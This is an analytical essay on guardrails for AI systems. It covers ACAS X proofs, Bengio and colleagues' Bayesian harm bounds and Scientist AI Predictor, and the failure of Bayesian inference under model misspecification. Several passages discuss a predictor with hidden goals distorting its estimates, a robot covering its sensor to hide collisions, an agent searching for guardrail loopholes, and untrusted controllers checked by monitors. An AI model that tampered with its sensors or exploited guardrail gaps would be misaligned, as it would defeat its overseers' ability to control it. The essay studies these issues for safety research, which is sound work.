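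Not every such point is dangerous, because ACAS X can correct its advice a few seconds later and sometimes delays a disruptive alert on purpose. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) extended the proof to advice that later advice can correct. Depending on the assumed reaction times and accelerations, between 32 million and 899 million points still failed, at most 0.14% of the table. Some of these are also false alarms, because the conditions in the proof are sufficient for safety but not always necessary. The comparison may also miss real faults, because it covers only the points stored in the table, and interpolation can produce different advice between them. Jeannin and colleagues therefore describe it as a thorough test of the table rather than a verification. They also report that the ACAS X team had independently found one example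 of the unwanted behaviour by simulation.

Later work relaxed the assumption that the other aircraft flies straight. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021) treats an encounter as a game in which the other pilot may manoeuvre in the least helpful way, and identifies conditions under which the first pilot can always avoid a collision. The proof still has to limit how sharply the other aircraft can accelerate, because no strategy can reliably escape a more manoeuvrable aircraft. It also shows only that a safe manoeuvre exists, not that the ACAS X table will recommend it.

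In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany after TCAS and an air traffic controller gave conflicting instructions and one crew followed the controller. A proof that assumes pilots follow a collision-avoidance system's advice does not cover such a case.

ACAS X is good evidence that an explicit model can improve a safety-critical system and that a second model can expose faults in it. It comes with no guarantee that aircraft will never collide. Conditions were also unusually favourable, because a few numbers describe an encounter between two aircraft, the physics is well understood, and everyone agrees on what counts as a collision.

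### Does a world model only move the problem?

Critics doubt that the approach can extend much further. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software testing tool, argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that a world model has not solved the problem of showing that an AI is safe but has "just moved it around a bit". People still have to show that the model matches the world, and he would rather they spent that time studying the threats directly. Andrew Dickson makes a similar argument about the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers verified properties of its software, but that proof did not cover the physical landing or a faulty transistor.

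Nora Ammann, who now directs Safeguarded AI, accepts that the guarantees concern a model. She replies that a sound overapproximation can still support useful conclusions, because it must be correct but need not be exact. She also repeats that a model at least makes its assumptions explicit, which has practical value. For example, Jeannin and colleagues named straight flight as a limitation of their ACAS X proof, and two of them later helped replace it with a weaker assumption. But writing an assumption down does not make it more likely to be true, so the critics are still right on their main point, that the proof provides neither the value of ε nor evidence that the overapproximation is sound.

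Hatfield-Dodds's objection to verifying neural networks themselves is less damaging. He points out that even a small language model has billions of parameters, far more than verification tools can usefully handle. Ammann replies that the proposal does not require proofs about the weights of large models. The ACAS X table was also too large to verify directly, so Jeannin and colleagues proved which advice was safe and then compared the table's advice with the result.

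The sharpest disagreement is about biology. Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro have proposed that DNA synthesis machines should have to prove that their products are safe for people. Hatfield-Dodds thinks this would take roughly a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Dickson argues that predicting a virus's effects would require simulating an entire human body, whereas in 2022 researchers could simulate only about 20 minutes of a single, very simple cell's life.

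Ammann answers that a cautious screen could make a much narrower check. It would compare every protein that a virus can make with every protein on the surface of human cells, and reject the virus if any pair might let it enter a cell. The screen would also reject some useful gene therapies, but it would not need to predict the course of a disease. This is a fair reply to the demand for a complete simulation, but it does not show that the screen would be sound. That would require a complete list of the relevant proteins and reliable predictions of how they interact. The screen also would not rule out DNA that causes harm by another route. A machine that provably refuses to make any pathogen on a fixed list, which Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest, is a more realistic goal, but its guarantee covers only those pathogens.

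Dickson also asks how anyone could know that a proof describes a particular machine, which might contain a defect or a hidden back door. Ammann suggests using cryptography and tamper-resistant hardware to tie the proof to the machine. That would make it harder to substitute a different machine, but people would then have to trust the hardware. They may therefore still need to carry out physical inspections, even if anyone can check the proof on paper.

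Ammann and Hatfield-Dodds disagree less about scope than they first appear to. Ammann recommends the approach for areas with a solid scientific basis, such as electrical grids and supply chains, but doesn't think it suits chatbots or problems that depend on what particular individuals do. Hatfield-Dodds supports formal verification as one safety method among several. They disagree about how much valuable or dangerous AI work falls within those areas, which a proof cannot settle.

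Critics have also asked why a system with a real guarantee would need monitoring during use. The guarantee is conditional, and monitoring can provide evidence about whether the condition still holds. Ammann describes one way to build in the backup that Dalrymple and colleagues suggest. A capable but untrusted controller runs the system, and the verifier checks only that the system will stay where the backup could still bring it to safety over the next couple of steps. If the check fails, the backup takes over. Jeannin and colleagues proposed a related arrangement for ACAS X, in which software would compare each piece of advice with the safe regions and replace it if necessary. The model behind such a check can be much smaller than one that predicts everything the main controller might cause, but it must correctly predict when recovery is still possible.

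## Can a system that is unsure which model is true bound the risk of harm?

A verifier that works from a single world model inherits that model's mistakes. A system could instead keep many candidate models, update their probabilities as data arrive, and look for a bound on harm that holds whichever candidate is true. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proves theorems of this kind. The paper, presented at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence in 2025, provides a mathematical basis for the guardrail in Bengio's Scientist AI proposal.

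### Why the average is not a bound

Suppose the roadside robot has three theories about the traffic and gave each a prior of 1/3. After some observations, it considers crossing:

| Theory | Posterior | Probability of harm | Posterior × harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet road | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.0009 |
| Occasional traffic | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.004 |
| Fast traffic round a blind bend | 0.02 | 0.6 | 0.012 |

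The last column adds up to an average risk of about 0.017. But if the blind-bend theory is true, the real risk is 0.6, about 35 times the average.

Bengio and colleagues consider a set of theories, one of which is correct, though nobody knows which. Following the majority fails whenever the correct theory is in the minority. Relying only on the theory that predicts the most harm would be safe, but a single absurd theory could then block every action. The researchers therefore look for a theory that predicts a high risk of harm but is still plausible.

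Their Proposition 3.3 covers independent data, in which every observation is a separate draw from the same distribution. The guardrail picks the theory with the largest product of posterior and harm probability, here the blind bend, and uses that theory's harm probability, 0.6, as the bound. Once there are enough data, the true risk cannot exceed this bound, because the true theory eventually has the highest posterior. Another theory can then match or beat the true theory's product only if its harm probability is higher.

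The proposition does not specify how much data is enough, and with less the bound can fail. Suppose the blind-bend theory is true, but the leading theory, the quiet road, predicts a risk of 0.03 instead of 0.001. Its product rises to 0.027, so the guardrail now picks the quiet road. The higher prediction therefore lowers the bound from 0.6 to 0.03, although the real risk is still 0.6.

Theories that disagree only about rare events take especially long to tell apart. If the true collision rate is one in 100,000 crossings and a rival theory puts it at one in 10,000, the robot typically needs about 100,000 crossings before the evidence favours the true theory by 1,000 to one. A robot's data are also not independent, because its beliefs affect when it crosses and therefore what it observes.

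### A bound for an agent that learns as it acts

Proposition 4.5 drops the independence assumption. The user chooses δ, the acceptable chance that the guarantee fails, and α, a cut-off for plausibility. The guardrail ranks the theories by posterior and keeps each one whose posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. The bound is the highest harm probability among the theories it keeps:

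true risk ≤ highest risk among the theories kept, with probability at least 1 − δ, if α < δ × prior of the true theory

A guarantee at 95% confidence means δ = 0.05, so α must be below 0.05 × 1/3 ≈ 0.0167. The blind-bend theory has a posterior of 0.02 and stays in, which makes the bound 0.6. Accepting less confidence allows a higher α, and with α just under its limit the results are:

| Confidence | α must be below | Theories kept | Bound on the risk |
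|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.0167 | All three | 0.6 |
| 90% | 0.0333 | Quiet road, occasional traffic | 0.05 |
| 70% | 0.1 | Quiet road | 0.001 |

The bound falls twelvefold when the confidence level drops from 95% to 90%, even though the road is the same. The user must also choose the confidence level before seeing the posteriors, because choosing it afterwards to get a convenient answer would void the guarantee.

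The proof tracks the reciprocal of the true theory's posterior probability. Suppose a coin is fair, and the only rival theory is that it lands heads 90% of the time. Both theories start with probability 1/2, so the reciprocal starts at 2. Heads lowers the posterior of the fair-coin theory to 0.36 and raises the reciprocal to 2.8. Tails raises the posterior to 0.83 and lowers the reciprocal to 1.2. Because the coin is fair, these two outcomes are equally likely, and the average reciprocal after the flip is still 2.

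In general, the reciprocal of the true theory's posterior never rises on average. Jean Ville's 1939 inequality implies that such a quantity has at most a one-in-20 chance of ever reaching 20 times its starting value. So with probability at least 95%, the true theory's posterior never drops below a twentieth of its prior, however long the system runs. In the robot example, the prior is 1/3, so this lower bound is about 0.0167. With any smaller α, there is at least a 95% chance that the true theory stays on the list, and the highest risk estimate from the listed theories is then at least as high as the true risk.

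A weaker version, Proposition 4.3, does not require building the list. It divides the largest product of posterior and harm by δ times the prior of the true theory, which gives 0.012 / 0.0167 = 0.72 for the robot. At 99% confidence the result is 3.6, which sets no useful limit because a probability cannot exceed 1.

All these results assume that the true theory is among the candidates and has a positive prior. If it is missing, the guarantee doesn't hold, and the posterior may never settle on any theory. To set α, the user also needs to know roughly how large the true theory's prior is. This is easy with three equally likely theories, but if the prior halves for every extra bit of description, the user has to guess how complicated the true theory is. If it takes 30 bits to state, its prior is about one in a billion. At 95% confidence, the guardrail must then take into account every theory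 with a posterior above about one in 20 billion.

### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested guardrails based on these results in a simulated game, the "exploding bandit". At each step, an agent picks one of ten options, called arms. Each arm has ten visible features, each set to 0 or 1. A hidden list of ten zeros and ones determines which features are rewarded, and an arm's average reward is the number of rewarded features it has. The actual rewards also contain random noise. The agent's theories are the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible hidden lists.

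If a reward exceeds a fixed limit, the machine explodes and the episode ends. The agent favours arms with high expected rewards, so the arms it tends to choose are also the dangerous ones. Bengio and colleagues intended this to resemble cases in which profit conflicts with safety. They ran 10,000 episodes of at most 25 steps and compared four guardrails, each of which blocks an arm when its estimate of the risk exceeds a threshold:

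| Guardrail | Estimate of the risk |
|---|---|
| Proposition 3.3 | Risk under the theory with the largest posterior × harm |
| Proposition 4.5 | Highest risk among the theories that α keeps |
| Posterior average | Average risk over all theories |
| "Cheating" | True risk, which a real system would not know |

The cheating guardrail brought deaths close to zero at a low threshold, but at a threshold of 0.1 the agent died often even with this guardrail. An agent that took a 10% risk of death at every step would die in about 93% of full-length episodes, so limiting the risk of each action does little to limit the total risk. The posterior average also prevented deaths at low thresholds, but it allowed many at higher ones, and the agent generally earned less with it than with the cheating guardrail.

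The performance of the Proposition 4.5 guardrail depended heavily on α. With α near 0, it blocked almost everything, even at higher thresholds, because it tended to overestimate the risk, and both deaths and rewards were low. With α near 1, it blocked little and deaths were frequent. At intermediate values, it performed much like the posterior average, sometimes worse on both deaths and reward and sometimes better on both. The game's data violate Proposition 3.3's assumption of independence, but the guardrail based on that proposition was about as conservative as the Proposition 4.5 guardrail with a low α.

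With 1,024 equally likely theories, a 95% guarantee requires α below 0.05 / 1,024, or about 0.00005. Once α reaches about 0.001, the theorem guarantees nothing. In a separate test, the agent chose arms at random. For larger values of α, the estimated risk was at least as high as the true risk far more often than the theorem guarantees, but this was because of the less dangerous arms. When an arm's true risk was one half, a guardrail with a large α usually underestimated it.

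The experiment also met the theorem's main assumption by construction, because the simulator always drew the hidden list from the 1,024 the agent was considering, and the agent gave each one an equal prior. The results therefore show how much the agent loses through caution when the true list is among its candidates, but not how the guardrail behaves when the true list is missing.

### Overcaution and tampering

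Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution first among their open problems, because a simple theory can fit any amount of data and still wrongly predict that a harmless action is harmful. For example, a theory might correctly predict the outcome of every crossing so far but also predict that crossing in the rain is fatal. Only a crossing in the rain could refute it, and the guardrail blocks that crossing. They suggest letting the agent learn from a mentor who demonstrates safe behaviour. A mentor could show the robot that crossing in the rain is safe, but nobody can demonstrate the safety of an action that people have never taken.

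The paper's other open problems include estimating the posterior quickly enough, finding the cautious theories while the system is running, avoiding the need for a complete theory of the world in every calculation, and expressing harm in ordinary language. Developers would not have to write a formal rule for what counts as harm, but they would need a source of data about harm. The paper leaves the design of that source to future work.

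Data about harm may not distinguish actual harm from recorded harm. Suppose a robot learns about collisions from a sensor on its bumper. One theory predicts actual collisions, and another predicts what the sensor records. As long as the sensor works, both theories make the same predictions, so no amount of data changes their relative probability. If the robot covered the sensor, a collision would go unrecorded and the data would favour the theory about recordings. The system might then learn to treat unrecorded collisions as harmless.

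A very small α offers some protection because the guardrail then probably keeps both theories while the sensor works. If tampering is also harmful under the theory about actual collisions, the guardrail can block the first attempt. This is an advantage over following the single most probable theory, but it depends on the extreme caution that made the agent nearly useless in the bandit game.

### A predictor without a stake in the outcome

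The propositions take the posterior as given, but in Scientist AI a neural network would have to estimate it. The network might acquire goals of its own and distort its estimates to further them. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* that suitable training makes this very unlikely, but they report no experiments. Most of them work at LawZero, the nonprofit that Bengio founded to build Scientist AI.

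Their Predictor would estimate the probability that a statement in ordinary language, mathematics or code is true. Robert Wiblin's summary of an interview with Bengio describes the change as replacing "What would a human say next?" with "What is probably true?"

The change starts with the training data, which a process called epistemic contextualisation would sort into two forms. Direct measurements, the outputs of computations and proven statements would appear as facts. Everything else would become a record that somebody said something, with the source and date. As in the 2025 proposal, the truth of the claim is a latent variable, but a second component, the Explainer, must now include that variable among the possible causes of the claim. The network thus learns to explain what people write instead of imitating it. Bengio and colleagues list requirements for the sorting process but do not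 provide an algorithm.

The other main idea is to train the Predictor without regard to the consequences of its answers. If developers rewarded a market forecaster whenever prices moved as it had predicted, it could do well by issuing forecasts that moved the market. The Predictor would instead learn from a fixed dataset, and developers could not reward it, or choose between versions of it, based on what happened after its answers were published. It could still predict the effects of publishing an answer. Developers could add the observed effects to the dataset for a later training run, but only as ordinary records.

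Bengio and colleagues express this idea as a mathematical symmetry. A relabelling of future outcomes is permitted if it leaves the past and all prior probabilities unchanged. Training is consequence-invariant if it treats a predictor and its relabelled counterpart alike. In one example, a number moves up or down by one at each step, and the published forecast affects the odds. Swapping up and down is a permitted relabelling. A predictor with this symmetry cannot steer the number to +5 from both sides of 0, because any pull towards +5 on one side must match an equal pull towards −5 on the other. It could still steer the number to 0, which the swap leaves in place. Bengio and colleagues prove that the exact posterior has this symmetry, but acknowledge that outsiders would find it hard to test whether a training process does.

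A guardrail would use the Predictor to estimate how much releasing an answer would increase the probability of a specified harm, compared with withholding it. If the increase reached a threshold, the system would withhold the answer. This assumes that withholding an answer is the safe choice, which might not be true when a doctor needs it in an emergency.

### What Theorem 5.26 bounds

The main safety result, Theorem 5.26, concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor. A predictor counts as dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the probability of the specified harm by more than an agreed amount, relative to never answering. The theorem sorts predictors into bands according to their training loss, which measures how far their answers are from the posterior. At every stage of training,

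P(dangerous predictor) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the network's weights are random. C_bad is the largest factor by which training multiplies that share within a band. If at most one predictor in a billion is dangerous in each band before training, and training raises that share at most 1,000-fold, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million. If training can raise the share a billionfold, the bound is 1, so it guarantees nothing.

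In the proof, the share in each band before training is at most R_shell, and training multiplies it by at most C_bad, so the share after training is at most C_bad × R_shell. The overall chance is a weighted average over the bands, so it has the same bound. Bengio and colleagues describe the theorem as algebraic once one grants that C_bad exists. Its practical value depends on the sizes of C_bad and R_shell. They estimate neither, and state that neither can be computed directly in practice.

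They give two reasons to expect small values. First, a predictor would have to make many errors that fit together to cause serious harm. In their example, a mental-health chatbot harms 100 users through 100 critical exchanges each, and the guardrail must wrongly judge all 10,000 exchanges safe. If 1% of predictors made any given error and the errors were independent, the share making all of them would be 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. Second, they argue that training gives these predictors no advantage, since nothing in it rewards harm.

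That figure depends almost entirely on the assumption that errors are independent. A network that failed to recognise gradual psychological harm would make all 10,000 errors for one reason. If 1% of predictors had that blind spot, 1% would be dangerous. Bengio and colleagues state that the figure is only illustrative and that the theorem does not assume independence. In their appendix, they acknowledge that dangerous predictors might not be rare if harmful errors coincide with changes to the network that barely affect its training loss.

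R_shell would be hard to measure because a trained network has a much lower loss than almost any random one. Drawing random networks and counting the dangerous ones would therefore reveal little about the low-loss bands that matter. Bengio and colleagues suggest using sampling methods from statistical physics to search narrow bands for dangerous predictors. A search that found many would refute a claim that R_shell is small, though the claim could still be false if the search found none.

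They also offer a simpler result for readers who doubt that C_bad is small. As computing power grows, the Predictor should approach the exact posterior, and the system will be safe in the limit if a guardrail based on the exact posterior is safe. The safety of that guardrail is a further assumption, because individually acceptable answers can add up to an unacceptable risk. Suppose each of 100 answers raises the log-odds of a disaster by 0.05, where the log-odds are the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p) and p is the probability of the disaster. If the increases add, the log-odds rise by 5, which multiplies the odds by about 148 and turns a risk of one in a million into about one in 6,700.

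### Risks outside the theorem

Proposition 4.5 bounds the true risk, provided the true theory is among the candidates. Theorem 5.26 gives a weaker guarantee, because it defines danger using the posterior itself. If the training data contained nothing about fog, the posterior might assign a low probability of harm to crossing in fog, and a predictor that reproduced this mistake exactly would not count as dangerous. Bengio and colleagues state that their theorems do not settle whether the posterior reflects the relevant hazards. Like the propositions, their theory assumes that a correct causal model is among the candidates. They defend this assumption by arguing that computer programs of unlimited length can express every known scientific model.

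The argument addresses hidden goals in the Predictor, which are only one way for a guardrail to fail. It does not cover errors caused by too little data or computing power, people who misuse accurate predictions, or users who craft queries to fool the network. It also excludes agents built on top of the Predictor, interactions between several Predictors, and datasets deliberately designed to produce harmful predictions.

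LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the press release for the paper, claims that there is "no trade-off between accuracy and safety", meaning that the pressure towards accurate answers also discourages deception. A cautious guardrail can still lose most of the reward, as the bandit experiment shows. The release also acknowledges that the safety case rests on assumptions and is not an absolute guarantee. *AI Safety* (2026) treats Scientist AI as one component of a wider system, to be combined with independent verification and operational controls.

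### Would it tell us what it knows?

A network may contain information that does not appear in its answers. Researchers call extracting this information "eliciting latent knowledge", after a 2021 report by Paul Christiano and colleagues. The worry for a guardrail is that its network could represent a danger internally but still rate the action as safe.

In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) argues that safety does not require a full solution to the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). Suppose the Predictor sorts statements into true, false and unknown. It trains on statements whose truth is certain, so with enough data and computing power its confident answers should become reliable. At worst, it answers "unknown" when it could have worked out the answer. A guardrail can block the action whenever the answer is "unknown", so these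 unnecessary "unknown" answers make the system less useful but not less safe.

Future harm is rarely certain either way, so Bengio would have the guardrail act on whether the posterior probability of harm is below a threshold. For example, the prior and the data determine whether the posterior probability of a collision is below 0.001, even though the collision itself remains uncertain. The result would still describe only the posterior, including any mistakes in it.

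The argument also holds only in the limit. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that any finitely trained Predictor may be overconfident on some queries, though these should become rare as training continues. Their rarity among ordinary queries offers little protection if a capable agent chooses the actions the guardrail judges, because the agent could search for the exceptions. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* lists such loopholes among its open problems.

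Bengio, asked what might prove hardest in the programme, said he could not completely rule out that the meaning of the latent variables would drift. For example, the network might learn to use "this action is harmful" to mean "people would call this action harmful". Bengio and colleagues reply that a distorted meaning would fit badly with the many paraphrases, measurements and contradictions in the data, and so would raise the training loss. This seems plausible for common physical facts but less convincing for harms that people consistently fail to notice, because both meanings would fit nearly all the evidence equally well. Bengio suggests testing whether the Predictor uses words as an ordinary language model does, which could detect strange meanings but not mistakes that people share.

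Bengio and colleagues also answer the objection that a hidden process in the network could produce sensible explanations while giving deceptive answers about safety. The Explainer must give its reasons in ordinary language, the Predictor assigns each a probability, and training penalises reasons that do not support the conclusion. They accept that this only partly solves the problem, because the network might hold beliefs that it cannot express as statements. For the remaining cases they argue that coordinated deception is rare, which depends on C_bad and R_shell, neither of which has been measured.

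### Is the Predictor still an explicit model?

The bandit agent's model is fully explicit. Anyone can list its 1,024 theories, recalculate the posterior and see which theory caused the guardrail to block an arm.

The Predictor's world model is explicit mainly in the mathematical definition of its target. That definition sets a prior over causal models, each expressed as a program, and the data then determine the posterior. But nobody writes out these models or calculates their probabilities. The network gives one probability per query, and Bengio and colleagues state that its answers will never form an exactly consistent probability distribution, so it might answer two equivalent questions differently.

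People could still inspect more of this system than of a typical neural world model, because its variables have names in ordinary language. A user can ask for the probability of any statement, and the Explainer can show which statements contributed to an answer and sometimes how they depend on one another. On Dalrymple and colleagues' scale, the system comes closest to level 2, where a learned system generates causal models for people to test. An auditor could challenge a stated reason but could not trace why the network gave it a probability of 0.02 instead of 0.002. In the robot example, the blind-bend theory would stay on the list at one of those probabilities but not the other.

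## What happens to the probabilities when the model is wrong?

The guarantees described so far hold only if the model, or one of several candidates, is close enough to the truth. Suppose fog settles over the road and the robot's sensor now detects half of the cars instead of 90%, while its model keeps the old figure. After one silent reading, the model puts the risk of crossing at about one in 430. The true risk is 0.2 × 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.855) ≈ 0.011, or one in 90, which is almost five times as high. Further readings widen the gap:

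| Silent readings | Risk according to the model | True risk in fog | True risk ÷ model's risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 430 | 1 in 90 | 5 |
| 2 | 1 in 4,000 | 1 in 170 | 24 |
| 3 | 1 in 39,000 | 1 in 310 | 120 |

With a limit of one in 1,000, the verifier approves the crossing after the second reading, although the true risk at that point is six times the limit.

A model is misspecified when it does not allow for the true process. Jewson (2026) points out in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* that more data generally doesn't fix this. Observations eventually outweigh a poor prior, but a wrong likelihood distorts how every new observation updates the probabilities.

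### The least bad hypothesis

A model that can learn about its sensor may still go wrong, because Bayes' rule only compares the model's hypotheses with each other. Suppose the robot's model has two hypotheses with equal priors: the sensor works and detects 90% of cars, or it has failed and detects 5%. The designers drive 100 cars past the robot in fog, and it detects 50 of them.

One detection and one miss together have a probability of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 if the sensor works and 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475 if it has failed. Each such pair is therefore about 1.9 times as likely with a working sensor, and after 50 pairs the posterior favours a working sensor by about 75 trillion to one. But the probability that a working sensor would detect exactly 50 cars out of 100 is only about 5 in a trillion trillion. Anyone who compared the 50 detections with the expected 90 would see that something was wrong,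 but applying Bayes' rule does not involve that comparison.

Statisticians measure the misfit with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If g(y) is the true probability of an observation *y* and p(y) is its probability under a hypothesis, then

divergence = Σ g(y) × ln( g(y) / p(y) )

In the fog, this is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1) ≈ 0.51 for the working sensor and 0.83 for the failed one. The difference of 0.32 determines how fast the posterior becomes certain, since each car multiplies the odds in favor of the working sensor by about e^0.32 ≈ 1.38 on average. The 0.51 between the better hypothesis and the truth has no effect on the posterior.

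Robert Berk showed in 1966 that a posterior tends to concentrate on the hypotheses with the smallest divergence from the truth. In 2012 Bas Kleijn and Aad van der Vaart showed that, under certain conditions, the posterior approaches a normal distribution centred on the closest hypothesis and narrows as data accumulate. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* gives conditions for similar concentration in models too flexible to be described by a finite list of parameters.

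This false certainty can defeat the cautious guardrail in Bengio and colleagues' Proposition 4.5, which uses the highest risk among the theories that are still plausible. Before the 100 cars, the guardrail includes both theories about the sensor. If the sensor has failed, silence gives no information about the road, so the bound on the risk of crossing is 0.02, safely above the true 0.011. After the 100 cars, the failed-sensor theory has a posterior of about one in 75 trillion, so the guardrail excludes it and the bound falls to 0.0023. The extra data has made the bound invalid, because it is now below the true risk.

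### Intervals and tails

Even when the posterior settles on the right value, it can overstate how precisely the data determine that value. For example, a model might estimate an average from *n* independent readings, assuming that each has a variance of 1 when the true variance is 4. The model's 95% interval extends 1.96/√n on either side of the estimate, but the estimate's true standard deviation is 2/√n. The interval therefore reaches only 0.98 standard deviations each way and contains the true average about 67% of the time. More readings don't improve this coverage, because the interval and the standard deviation shrink at the same rate.

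The problem is worse for stricter claims. If the same model produces an upper limit that the true value should exceed only once in a million times, the true value will exceed it nearly 9,000 times in a million.

A model that estimated the variance from the data would avoid this mistake. But if it received four copies of every reading and treated them as independent, as might happen with video frames taken in quick succession, its interval would again be half as wide as it should be.

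In general, the width of the posterior depends on H, the curvature of the log-likelihood at its peak. The estimate's actual variance follows the "sandwich" formula, H⁻¹JH⁻¹/n, where J is the variance of the log-likelihood's slope across observations. If the model is correct, J equals H, and the posterior's variance matches the estimate's actual variance. In the example, H is 1 and J is 4. *Misspecified Bernstein-Von Mises theorem for hierarchical models* (2023) points out that the posterior can be too wide as well as too narrow. If the true variance in the example were 0.25, the same 95% interval would contain the true average more than 99.9% of the time.

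Rare events depend on the tails of a distribution, where a model can be wrong by a much larger factor. Imagine that a model assumes normally distributed errors and learns their mean and variance. Whatever the true distribution, the closest normal distribution in the Kullback–Leibler sense is the one with the same mean and variance. If the truth is a Student *t* distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, which produces extreme values more often, the model eventually learns the correct variance. Measured in standard deviations, the probabilities are then:

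| Event | Normal model | True distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Error within 2 either way | 95.4% | 95.9% |
| Error above 5 | 0.0000003 | 0.0016 |

A designer who checked only the usual two-standard-deviation range would find that the model matched the readings almost perfectly. But errors above five standard deviations occur about once in 600 readings, while under the model the probability is one in 3.5 million. More data makes the variance estimate more precise but doesn't change the shape of the tail.

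### When the posterior misses even the best hypothesis

In these examples the posterior at least finds the closest hypothesis. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014; journal version 2017) found in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* that it may not do so in an ordinary regression problem.

In the experiment, a coin toss determined each data point. On heads, the horizontal position *x* was a random number between −1 and 1, and the height *y* was random noise around zero. On tails, the point was exactly (0, 0). The candidate models were polynomial curves with up to 50 powers of *x*, and each assumed equal noise at every position. None was correct, because the tails points had no noise. But the flat line at zero, one of the candidates, gave the best possible predictions of *y* and had a substantial prior probability.

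With 100 points, the posterior nevertheless favoured wiggly curves that predicted new points badly. In Grünwald and van Ommen's wider experiments, it moved towards increasingly complex models as the sample grew. In a related set-up with a single large model, the posterior eventually converged on the best answer, but needed far more data than it would have if the model had been correct. When they removed the difference in noise, ordinary Bayesian inference worked very well.

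The points at (0, 0) lie exactly on the right line, but they still cause trouble because a posterior averages its candidates, and the average can behave unlike any of them. Curves that agree at zero and disagree elsewhere average to a prediction that is precise at zero and vague elsewhere. This imitates the uneven noise, which no single candidate can do. The average therefore scores well on the probabilities it gives the data, even though its central prediction is poor.

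Grünwald and van Ommen showed the posterior failing in simulations but did not prove that it fails in this setting, and they caution that whether real data cause the same trouble needs further study. Grünwald and John Langford had earlier proved a similar result for a more artificial classification problem. The simulations still matter for safety arguments because they show that designers cannot simply fall back on the common assumption that a wrong model will yield the best approximation it contains. The theorems that guarantee this require stronger conditions than the corresponding theorems for correct models.

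### Remedies and their costs

The remedy that Grünwald and van Ommen propose is to make the model learn more slowly. Tempering, as statisticians call this, raises the likelihood to a power *w* between 0 and 1:

posterior ∝ prior × likelihoodʷ

Setting *w* to 1 gives the ordinary posterior, and setting it to 0 ignores the data. SafeBayes sets *w* by testing how well the model predicts each new observation from the earlier ones. In the experiment with 100 points, this gave a *w* of about 0.4 and much better predictions than the ordinary posterior. When the model was correct, the predictions were hardly any worse.

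But a single power cannot correct every error. For the robot in fog, *w* ≈ 0.285 makes the odds after a silent reading correct, but it also weakens the alarms, which remain informative in fog. After an alarm, the tempered model puts the probability of a car at 0.20, when the correct figure is 0.53. When the weather clears, the robot needs five silent readings instead of two to bring its estimated risk below one in 1,000. Jewson points out more generally that one value of *w* usually cannot correct the uncertainty about all of a model's parameters. Tempering also adds no new hypotheses, so a normal model still has normal tails.

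Coarsened posteriors rest on the weaker assumption that the model could produce data close to the observed data, rather than exactly equal to them. *Inference in the presence of model-form uncertainties* (2026) notes that tempering approximates a coarsened posterior when the sample is large. In Jeffrey Miller and David Dunson's version, *w* is *a*/(*a* + *n*), where *n* is the number of readings and *a* expresses how far the designers trust the model. Somebody has to choose *a*, and the choice largely determines the answer. If *a* is 100, then 10,000 readings count as about 99, and a million count as just under 100. This prevents false certainty, but also the justified certainty that a strict safety limit requires.

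Other methods limit the influence of unusual observations. Ordinary Bayesian inference is sensitive to them because the logarithm of a probability falls without limit as the probability approaches zero. *Robust Bayesian Inference via Variational Approximations of Generalized Rho-Posteriors* (2026) warns that one corrupted observation can move the posterior arbitrarily far from the truth. For example, a model might have a flat prior and assume normal noise with a standard deviation of 1. After 99 readings of zero and a faulty one of 1,000, it assigns 95% probability to the average being between 9.8 and 10.2, although no reading is near 10.

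Replacing the normal distribution with one that has heavier tails reduces this effect. Statisticians can also replace the log-likelihood with a measure of fit that penalises outliers less. Jewson explains that this is legitimate because Bayes' rule is the solution to a more general problem, in which the posterior balances fit to the data against closeness to the prior. But a new measure of fit has no natural scale, so statisticians must calibrate the width of the posterior separately. Different measures also lead to different answers when the model is wrong.

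These methods are especially dangerous in safety work, where the unusual observations may be the hazard. If one car in 1,000 travels at twice the speed limit, a method that discounts such readings will estimate the typical speed well but underestimate the threat from the fastest cars.

When designers know which part of a model is suspect, they can isolate it. *Simulation-based Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (2025) describes "cutting feedback", which divides a model into modules and stops a suspect one from influencing the rest. For the robot, this might mean preventing fog-affected readings from changing its estimate of how busy the road is. Cutting feedback does not protect against a fault that nobody suspects.

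Imprecise probabilities apply Bayes' rule to intervals like those in a sound overapproximation. If the designers know only that the sensor detects between 50% and 90% of cars, the risk after one silent reading is between 0.0023 and 0.011, and a cautious verifier uses the higher figure. The robot again has to wait for five silent readings, even in clear weather. Unlike tempering, this method handles alarms sensibly, giving a probability between 0.53 and 0.67 that a car is coming. But if thicker fog cuts detection to 30%, below the assumed range, the true risk after five silent readings is almost five times the limit.

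A more flexible model would avoid many of these problems, but Jewson warns that flexibility should not come at the expense of a simpler model's structure and interpretability, and that even very complex models may be misspecified. The loss of interpretability is a problem for advocates of explicit models, who claim it as one of the main advantages of their approach.

### Reactor accidents, computed and observed

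The nuclear industry has used explicit models of rare disasters since the 1970s. Its method, probabilistic risk assessment, starts with events that could cause an accident, such as a pipe break or an earthquake. Analysts trace which safety systems might then fail, and combine the failure rates of components into a yearly frequency of damage to the reactor core. The US National Academies describe the result as a set of scenarios with their likelihoods and consequences, and say the set must be "complete", or at least include all the important scenarios.

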